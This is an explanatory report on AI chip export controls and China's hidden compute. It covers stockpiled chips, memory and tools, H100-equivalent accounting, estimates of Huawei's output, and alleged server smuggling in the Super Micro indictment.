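# Stockpiled, smuggled and uncounted AI chips as hidden compute reserves of rival states

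## What hidden compute is and which chips are restricted

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after chips, while AMD, also American, and China's Huawei sell competing ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Chinese buyers have bought chips before new rules took effect, obtained restricted chips through third countries, rented chips in foreign data centres and turned to domestic makers. Outsiders therefore know only roughly how much AI compute China can use. Nearly all the public evidence on the restricted countries concerns China.

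A hidden reserve is compute that a state can use but that an outside observer's estimate leaves out. It may include chips already in use, chips stored in warehouses, and parts not yet assembled.

The value of such a reserve depends on whether its owner wants to train models or deploy them. During training, large numbers of connected chips pass data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, often for weeks or months. Deployment, also called inference or serving, is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Training requires heavy arithmetic and fast links between chips, while deployment depends more on memory, because a chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory as it writes an answer.

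### The H100-equivalent and its limits

A bare count of chips means little when one model of chip does the work of several others. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, by a simple division:

H100e per chip = peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100

The method comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts "dense" operations, so the figure excludes the speed a chip can gain by skipping zeros.

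Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 2.5 times as many of these operations as an H100, so it counts as 2.5 H100e. A server with eight B200s holds 20 H100e, and a shipment of 10,000 B200s adds 25,000 H100e. It would take about 167,000 H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip, to match that shipment.

The H20 also shows a weakness of H100e as a unit. Nvidia designed the chip for Chinese customers, to fit under a US limit on arithmetic. It has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 but high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's attempt to count every chip within China's reach, uses Epoch AI's data and puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at about 1.5 million, or about 224,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably stronger than the H100 at serving models. If one H20 only matches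 one H100 at that task, those chips can serve as much as 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times what the converted figure suggests. A total in H100e is therefore closer to a measure of training capacity, and it understates the serving capacity of a country with many H20s.

The calculation also leaves out the links between chips. Nvidia's H800 scores the same as the H100, although it exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which matters in a large training run. The calculation also doesn't account for whether a chip performs as its maker promises. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always do, and regards the quality of Huawei's hardware and software as an open question. The conversion is therefore probably too low for the H20 in deployment and perhaps too high for Huawei's chips, and even a perfect count of chips would leave some doubt about what they can do. ChinaTalk acknowledges most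 of these limits but uses the unit because it has no better one.

### Four sources an observer may miss

A restricted state can get compute by buying chips legally before a ban, smuggling them in, making them in domestic factories, or renting compute abroad. Observers misjudge each source for a different reason.

Legal purchases are the best documented because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue, but there are still gaps. Nvidia sold its A100 worldwide, so ChinaTalk had to estimate how many went to China. This problem hardly arises with a model designed only for Chinese customers. Stockpiling, which means buying chips, parts or tools beyond present need because the buyer expects a restriction, makes compute harder to estimate because sales records don't show whether the buyer ever installed the goods.

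Smuggled chips do not appear as sales to China. They usually get there by diversion, which means that someone sends a legally sold chip on to a buyer or country not allowed to receive it. Often a pass-through buyer orders the chips as if for itself and forwards them to someone else, so the seller records an ordinary sale to a firm in, say, Southeast Asia. Observers have to rely on court cases, press investigations and mismatches between records. Their counts can also be too high because, as Epoch AI points out, most of these diversions are allegations by prosecutors and journalists that no court has confirmed, and some of the chips may never have arrived.

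Company reports provide information on China's domestic chips, and several of the makers plan to list on a stock exchange, which will require them to publish more. But chip counts leave out stockpiles of foreign-made dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a packaging plant can later turn into chips. A die is the bare piece of silicon that becomes a working chip once a factory packages it with HBM, a scarce component of every leading AI chip.

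Remote access, which means renting time on chips in another country, leaves the fewest traces in the renter's own country. The chips sit in a foreign data centre, often belong to a cloud company, and appear in the host country's import figures. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, none would say. Rented compute is also less dependable than compute at home, because the owner can end the contract and a government can forbid it. A state planning for a crisis would presumably give it less weight than chips on its own soil.

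### Stocks, idle chips and the observer's knowledge

A stock is what a state holds on a given date, while a flow is what it gains over a period. The two are connected in an obvious way:

stock at the end of a year = stock at the start + chips acquired − chips that failed or went out of use

Estimators seldom know how many chips have stopped working. ChinaTalk's total doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, so it counts chips acquired and may overstate how many still work.

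Two figures from November 2026 show how much a stockpile of chips can exceed a quarter's licensed sales. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to two unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. According to the Reuters story, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in mainland China in the autumn of 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 64,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the stockpile. Either the stockpiled chips arrived over several quarters or by other routes, or one of the figures is wrong.

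The Hong Kong chips are also idle, so their utilisation, meaning the share of a whole stock that is doing useful work, is zero. ChinaTalk counts H200s one for one with H100s, which would make the stockpile worth about 600,000 H100e. An estimate of what China runs today should exclude these chips because they add nothing to its current training or deployment. They could add a good deal later, so an estimate of what China could run next year should probably include them. Anyone comparing two published totals has to check whether each one measures present or potential use.

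Whether a reserve of chips is hidden depends on what the observer knows. The Hong Kong store was hidden from the public until Reuters became the first to publish its size, but Nvidia or the American officials who licensed the exports may already have known about much of it.

A published estimate therefore makes a reserve less hidden, even when the estimator has located none of it. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes an allowance for smuggled and rented chips that no investigator has traced. A reader who accepts that total has counted those chips but still doesn't know where they are, who controls them or what they are doing. If the allowance is too high, the hidden reserve is negative, because the observer credits the rival with more compute than it has.

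### The US controls, 2022 to 2026

American export rules mostly work by requiring a licence, and officials long presumed that they would refuse licences for the strongest AI chips. A chip can therefore come back on sale if officials change how they review applications.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of these rules, issued the first set on 7 October 2022. Its limits on chipmaking tools took effect the same day and its limits on AI chips on 21 October. The chip rule applied two tests, arithmetic performance and the speed of a chip's links to other chips, and it blocked exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic performance but slower links. Chinese customers bought them legally for about a year.

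Two rules issued on 17 October 2023 closed that loophole. One tightened the limit on chips' computing performance, which stopped exports of the A800 and H800, and extended the licence requirement to more countries to make circumvention harder. The other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered more chipmaking tools. According to the bureau, the two rules served to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. Nvidia then released the H20, which complied with the new limit.

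The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended licence requirements to certain kinds of HBM and more chipmaking tools. It also expanded American jurisdiction over tools that foreign companies make with US technology, because the bureau had found that Chinese firms kept buying them. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the memory controls and most of the tool controls, which left about four weeks for last shipments. Moving a tool from a warehouse to the factory that was its intended user at the time of export does not count as a transfer within the country, so it does not need the licence required for such transfers. A Chinese chipmaker could therefore install tools after the deadline that it had received before it.

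The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department ended the H20's exemption by requiring a licence for it, which halted sales. Washington lifted the restriction in July. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. According to Financial Express, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a 25% tariff applies when they enter the country on their way to China. Blackwell chips and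 their Rubin successors remained banned.

The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad, according to Epoch AI's reading of the rules in April. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it no longer shipped licensed Hopper chips to China but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

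The table lists the main Nvidia chips and their dates. The ratios for the A100, A800 and H20 are calculated from ChinaTalk's unit counts and converted totals.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 0.32 | until October 2022 |
| A800 | about 0.32 | until October 2023 |
| H100 | 1 | stopped from October 2022 |
| H800 | 1 | until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 0.15 | until April 2025; US restriction lifted in July 2025 |
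| H200 | about 1 | by individual licence since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| B200 | about 2.5 | never |

### China's own limits on Nvidia chips

Chinese buyers need permission from Beijing as well as Washington. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted its import. It has treated the H200 in much the same way, out of concern about dependence on American technology. The Information reported in July 2026 that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could receive permission to buy limited quantities for training, but that Beijing wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. If that ceiling holds, at least 400,000 of the H200s in Hong Kong cannot enter the mainland for lack of Chinese permission.

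The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, went through in August 2026. The American licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chips held on those terms don't fit neatly into any of the four sources, because a Chinese firm has bought them legally but may have to use them remotely. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

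Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explains the low numbers differently. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he points to a lack of Chinese orders for the H200 as the country builds up its own chip industry. That may be what the government wants, but it doesn't match the market, where the asking price of an eight-chip H200 server tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, and where, as CNA also reports, small quantities were entering through intermediaries. The large internet companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also looked for substitutes, ordering more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

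## Chips, memory and chipmaking tools bought before the controls took effect

Chinese companies bought finished chips, dies, memory and chipmaking tools before the American controls took effect. Finished chips work as soon as a data centre installs them. A packaging plant still has to join the dies and memory, while the tools can make new dies or memory for years. Sellers' accounts cover the finished chips fairly well. The evidence for dies and memory comes from laboratory teardowns and analysts' estimates, and the evidence for tools comes largely from equipment makers' sales in China.

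### Finished chips

ChinaTalk breaks its count of legal purchases down by model.

| Chip | Units bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | about 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | about 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | about 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | about 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | about 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | about 32,500 | 21,500 |

The total is just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 395,000 to 570,000. H20s make up nearly half of it, and measuring them in H100e understates their serving capacity. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100.

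Chinese customers bought A100s equivalent to about 31,000 H100s a year while the A100 was on sale, and A800s and H800s equivalent to about 155,000 H100s in the year before the October 2023 ban. Part of that increase came from the H800 being about three times as powerful as the A100. The number of chips bought per year rose only about 2.4 times. Demand for AI chips was still low when the A100 appeared in 2020, so growing demand alone could explain that rise, without a rush to buy before the ban.

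Estimates of legal purchases disagree, even though these should be easy to count. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses data from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis to put purchases of the A800 and H800 at 790,000, while ChinaTalk's figure is about 237,500. If the mix of the two models was the same in both counts, 790,000 chips would equal about 514,000 H100e, and the legal total would rise to roughly 820,000, far above ChinaTalk's upper limit. Nvidia designed both chips for China, so its revenue from the country should narrow the range of plausible estimates. ChinaTalk's interval is probably too narrow, unless CSIS's figure is wrong. The two sources are closer on the H20. CSIS projected a total of 1.9 million H20s and B20s, the B20 being a planned successor, across 2024 and 2025.

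These totals are not broken down by month, so it is hard to tell a last-minute rush from rising demand. The H20 allows a rough test. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024. If nearly all of them were H20s, ChinaTalk's 1.5 million leaves some 500,000 for the first three and a half months of 2025, a monthly rate about 70% above the 2024 average. Buyers may have feared a ban, but interest in the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot would have raised demand for inference chips in any case. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The subtraction also combines two separate estimates, so it is weak evidence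 of stockpiling.

Buyers may have hurried, but they didn't get everything they had ordered. The licence requirement of April 2025 froze H20 orders, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. Five months later, in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected that once licences came through, Nvidia would sell several hundred thousand H20s and H20Es (a version with more memory) that the sudden restriction had left in its inventory.

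The number of chips that arrived in time understates their value to China. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. According to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. An old H800 may therefore be more useful for training than a new Chinese chip with a similar H100e value.

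### Dies from TSMC

Huawei's Ascend line of AI chips includes the 910B, which contains one large processor die, and the more powerful 910C, which joins two. American and Taiwanese rules bar TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, from making such dies for Huawei. Huawei was supposed to rely on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart at least one of Huawei's best accelerators and found a 910B chip made by TSMC, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that a year later TechInsights announced it had also found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, along with older memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown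 is strong evidence of where the parts in the tested samples came from, but it can't establish how many such chips exist.

Huawei got the dies through intermediaries. TSMC's official customer was Sophgo, a Chinese company that Epoch AI describes as a shell. When reverse engineering showed that the chips made for Sophgo matched the dies in the 910B, TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. TSMC says it has complied with all regulations, but Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that an American investigation could end in a fine of more than $1 billion.

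Published counts of the dies vary. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of over 2 million shipped to Huawei shell companies, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. Both are minimums, so they can both be correct. Epoch AI instead gives a dollar figure of about $500 million for wafers bought through Sophgo in 2024. If that sum paid for all 2.9 million dies, each cost about $170, or about 1% of the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for one of Huawei's current chips.

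TSMC's dies made a large difference to Huawei's production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Those chips required at least 1.97 million working dies, or at least 2.5 million if one assembly in five failed. In principle, TSMC's dies could have supplied all of that production, so a high Ascend count for those years is weak evidence that SMIC was doing well.

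Some estimates of Huawei's output are much lower. Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and a target of 400,000 Ascends for 2025. But ChinaTalk counts 1.25 million 910Bs and 910Cs since the beginning of 2024, close to Patel and colleagues' 1.3 million. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the reported stock of dies unless Huawei left most of it unused.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. They did not expect this to stop production, because SMIC could by then make enough dies itself. That reasoning did not apply to Huawei's supply of memory.

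### The rush for foreign memory

The clearest case of stockpiling before a deadline involves high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Patel and colleagues, China obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung supplied 7 million, more than half of China's total, in the four weeks between the announcement of the American memory controls in December 2024 and the date by which exporters had to comply.

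Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to enter the supply chain for Western AI chips. Its Chinese customers passed the memory stacks on to Huawei. American officials and the press had signalled the memory restrictions months before they were announced, so buyers had time to arrange orders. The amount of warning seems to have mattered a great deal. The memory rule gave exporters a final month to deliver, while the H20 restriction left Nvidia holding several hundred thousand chips.

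Epoch AI's calculations can't independently confirm SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million, because they start from the same number. SemiAnalysis has also campaigned for tighter memory controls, which gives it a reason to stress how much got through. But the claim can be tested. At $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses to estimate later smuggling, 7 million stacks of 16 gigabytes would have cost about $1.7 billion. A sale of that size in one month should be visible in Samsung's accounts and in Korean trade figures. The teardowns of the 910C also fit the account, since they found older-generation memory from Korea.

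China's requests in trade talks are further evidence that memory was the scarce part. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

### Why the scarcest part limits output

A packaging plant needs a full set of parts for each chip. A 910C takes two dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, and some assemblies fail. The number of finished chips is therefore:

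finished chips = assembly yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose that Huawei had used all the TSMC dies and all 13 million stacks for 910Cs, with an assembly yield of 80%:

1. The 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million chips.
2. The 13 million stacks are enough for 1.625 million chips.
3. The dies run out first, so the plant starts 1.45 million assemblies, of which 1.16 million work. About 1.4 million stacks are left over.

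With a million more dies from SMIC, there are enough dies for 1.95 million chips, but the memory still covers only 1.625 million, so the plant finishes 1.3 million. The extra dies add only 140,000 chips and leave 650,000 dies without memory, so any further dies would add no more chips.

Patel and colleagues estimate that the memory could support 1.6 million 910Cs, before accounting for assembly failures. At a yield of 80%, the total falls to 1.3 million. If the packaging plant improved its yield to 90%, the same memory would produce about 1.46 million chips, and an observer who counted every imported part correctly would still miss the extra 160,000.

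Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough memory for all its dies, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. If it received a shipment of memory, Huawei could turn the spare dies into chips within months.

Epoch AI estimates in a similar way how much of the memory remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. At an assembly yield of 80%, the 910Bs used 1.5 million stacks and the 910Cs used 6.1 million. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, or about 215,000 H100e. By that measure, this is nearly as much compute as all the H20s that China bought.

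The result is sensitive because it is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei received 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for 410,000 chips, but at 70% it would be enough for only 150,000.

Smuggled memory adds to the uncertainty. Two distributors of Samsung's products, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sent restricted HBM to China after the deadline. According to Patel and colleagues, they shipped it attached to non-functional chips. Epoch AI attributes the distributors' revenue above its usual level to smuggling and converts it to gigabytes of memory at $15 each. It concludes that using smuggled memory in 910Cs in 2025 saved enough of the old stock for about 150,000 chips, which would raise the number of 910Cs Huawei could still make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch AI calls this part of its estimate highly speculative, and a distributor's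 revenue can indeed rise for reasons other than smuggling. Patel and colleagues believe this route closed after they exposed it, because the distributors' revenue returned to normal.

The old memory also has few uses. Most of it is eight-layer stacks of HBM2E, an older generation. Huawei's newer 950DT needs four faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes each, so the stockpiled parts don't fit. Huawei can use them up in 910Cs or leave them in storage. A stockpile of parts can lose much of its value when its owner changes chip designs.

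Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also had network switches for its large clusters made at TSMC through shell companies, and that it is stockpiling them. They offer less evidence for this than for the memory and processor dies.

### Chipmaking tools

Huawei uses up its stock of parts as it assembles chips, but a tool can keep processing wafers month after month. A standard wafer, the round slice of silicon on which a factory makes chips, fits about 80 whole dies of the size used in the 910C. Blablová and Rahman report that SMIC's yield in this class of manufacturing is below 50%, compared with about 90% at TSMC. If 40% of the dies work, a production line that handles 5,000 wafers a month makes about 1.9 million good dies a year. At that rate, it would replace the stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies in about 18 months. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's advanced capacity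 at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

A chipmaking tool adds capacity only while it keeps running. Chambers, valves and light sources wear out, and engineers must recalibrate the machine as these parts age. A line that runs 60% of the time because it lacks spare parts makes a third fewer wafers than one that runs 90% of the time. A buyer who expects to lose the manufacturer's support therefore needs to stockpile parts as well as machines, or find another supplier. Controls on components remain patchy. Patel and colleagues note that firms such as Switzerland's VAT Group can keep shipping critical subsystems because their governments have no matching controls. Huawei has also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment. Engineers take some imported machines apart, so spending on tools can overstate the capacity it adds.

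Differences between national rules have given Chinese buyers time. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its equipment controls, on the understanding that their own governments will act. Patel and colleagues find that matching rules often come six months later or never. In the meantime, American suppliers have to stop selling, while Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment from Japanese suppliers and pay extra for fast delivery. Many important suppliers have been earning well over 40% of their revenue in China. Some lithography machines never came under a full ban. The Dutch company ASML may still sell its NXT:1980 even to certain SMIC plants. The machine can make chips of the 7-nanometre class, the kind that Huawei uses, if the manufacturer exposes each layer several times.

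According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's network bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022. In 2024 it bought $7.3 billion worth, 27% more than in 2023, making it the fourth-largest customer in the world.

Much of this buying could be ordinary growth. China was building chip factories before 2022 and would have needed tools even if there had been no controls. Customs figures and sales records don't show whether a machine went into use. If buyers were stockpiling, orders should peak before a deadline and then fall, buyers should pay premiums for early delivery, and machines should stand idle. With ordinary growth, deliveries should continue after the deadline and output should rise soon after the machines arrive.

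CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, shows signs of both stockpiling tools and expanding production. In 2024 it bought years' worth of tools, evidently because it expected Washington to put it on a trade blacklist, though the listing never came. That is good evidence of stockpiling. But CXMT also grew. It was processing over 250,000 wafers a month in 2025 and expected to reach 300,000 by the end of that year, so at least some of the machines probably went into use rather than storage.

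A jump in a toolmaker's sales to China is not enough to show stockpiling. The Dutch company Besi leads the market for machines that bond finished dies directly to a wafer, a technique that China needs for stacking chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's revenue in the first six months of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter, although these machines were not under export controls. Chinese buyers may have feared a future rule, but they also had an ordinary reason to buy, because Huawei plans to stack its processor dies.

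Chinese companies probably bought many tools earlier than they otherwise would have, based on the evidence of rush fees and CXMT's purchases. There is less evidence that they hold a large reserve of idle machines. Many of the tools bought early probably went into factories the companies wanted to build anyway. If so, the controls changed the timing of purchases more than the eventual capacity.

CXMT's stock of tools has not yet ended the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made by drilling tiny vertical connections through memory dies and stacking them, which requires equipment that an ordinary memory line lacks. As of September 2025, CXMT had not yet installed the equipment it needed to convert its lines on a large scale, but it could still buy leading tools for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers.

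### How much the stocks still allow

Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used up its foreign memory by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million Ascend chips, the same number Huawei expects to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Epoch AI cites. The table shows the memory that goes into these chips. The H100e figures use Epoch AI's conversion method and add up to slightly less than its published total of 880,000 because of rounding.

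| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | HBM bought before the controls | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Two years after the controls took effect, memory bought before them still accounts for more than a third of Huawei's output in H100e. By the same calculation, Nvidia's output is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, so its output in H100e is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

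Patel and colleagues had been more pessimistic, predicting that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected the old stock to run out by the end of 2025. Their forecast that Chinese HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs was close. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading language models, and Huawei later planned half of its production around such memory.

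Because of that choice, the 950PR reads its memory at half the rate of the older 910C. Huawei has therefore aimed it at prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's whole prompt at once. Prefill takes more arithmetic and less memory access than writing the answer. Huawei reserves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the rest of inference.

The end of the TSMC supply probably influenced the new chips as well. Each has two dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of 665. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a smaller die is less likely to have one. If 40% of the larger dies work, about 58% of the smaller ones should, and more of them fit on each wafer. Huawei gave up some computing power per chip to get more working chips out of SMIC.

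Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, mainly on orders for the 950PR, according to the *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Although this is a company forecast and revenue depends on prices as well as volumes, it suggests that the shrinking stock of foreign parts has not caused sales to collapse.

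Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The 2026 figure also includes foreign HBM and slower memory, so the two percentages are not a forecast that Huawei will shrink. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would rise about eightfold over the two years, but its share would stay small because Nvidia's output would also grow, to nearly 100 million H100e.

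The estimate depends heavily on how fast CXMT can expand. Epoch AI takes its figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI then allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. The gradual expansion and the delay cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. An error of a few months would change the near-term figures considerably, but it wouldn't close a hundredfold gap.

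Huawei's gap with Nvidia comes less from scarce memory over time and more from weaker chips. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. By 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM, and its chips will do 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. More memory will therefore help Huawei less by then.

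Memory bandwidth is the better measure for deployment, and it shows a smaller gap. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% as much in 2028. Epoch AI also roughly calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030 under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

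Newly smuggled HBM could partly replace the old stockpile. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide, Epoch AI estimates that its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Smuggling in only as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide would still roughly double the number of Huawei's best chips.

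## Smuggling as court records show it

The strongest public evidence on smuggled chips comes from criminal prosecutions, most of them American. Prosecutors draw on purchase orders, bank transfers, shipping documents and private messages, and they often specify the model, number and price of the chips.

Court documents become stronger evidence as a case advances. A complaint or an indictment contains only accusations, and a grand jury can approve an indictment on probable cause after hearing only from prosecutors. A guilty plea is better evidence because the defendant admits the offence, and a conviction at trial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many of the defendants are charged with conspiracy, which prosecutors can prove without showing that any chips arrived, so even a conviction may not establish how many did.

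### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men linked to the company, which is not itself a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun worked as an outside broker.

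The scheme depended on a pass-through buyer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders approved, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave Super Micro false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

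Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice alleges that at least about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but it gives no total for the rest of the two years. If the allegation is right, the diverted servers were worth between $510 million and $2.5 billion. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, for example, gives that sum as the minimum the defendants conspired to divert.

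The fake servers narrow that range slightly. Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases, after the real machines had left for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. If every one was a replica of a diverted server worth about $300,000, the diverted servers were worth about $630 million, somewhat more than the $510 million minimum.

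That price is uncertain. A senior FBI official in New York said "hundreds" of servers were diverted, and if $510 million paid for 900 of them, each cost about $567,000. Either he was using "hundreds" loosely or many of the servers held newer, more expensive chips. According to Fortune (2026), the servers contained Nvidia's H200 and B200.

Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when the Commerce Department inspected a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them beforehand. Prosecutors also say Sun answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The footage is strong evidence that someone deceived the inspectors, but it can't show where the real servers went. Any reform of inspections would have to deal with the fact that counting boxes, or even servers, doesn't establish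 that working chips are inside.

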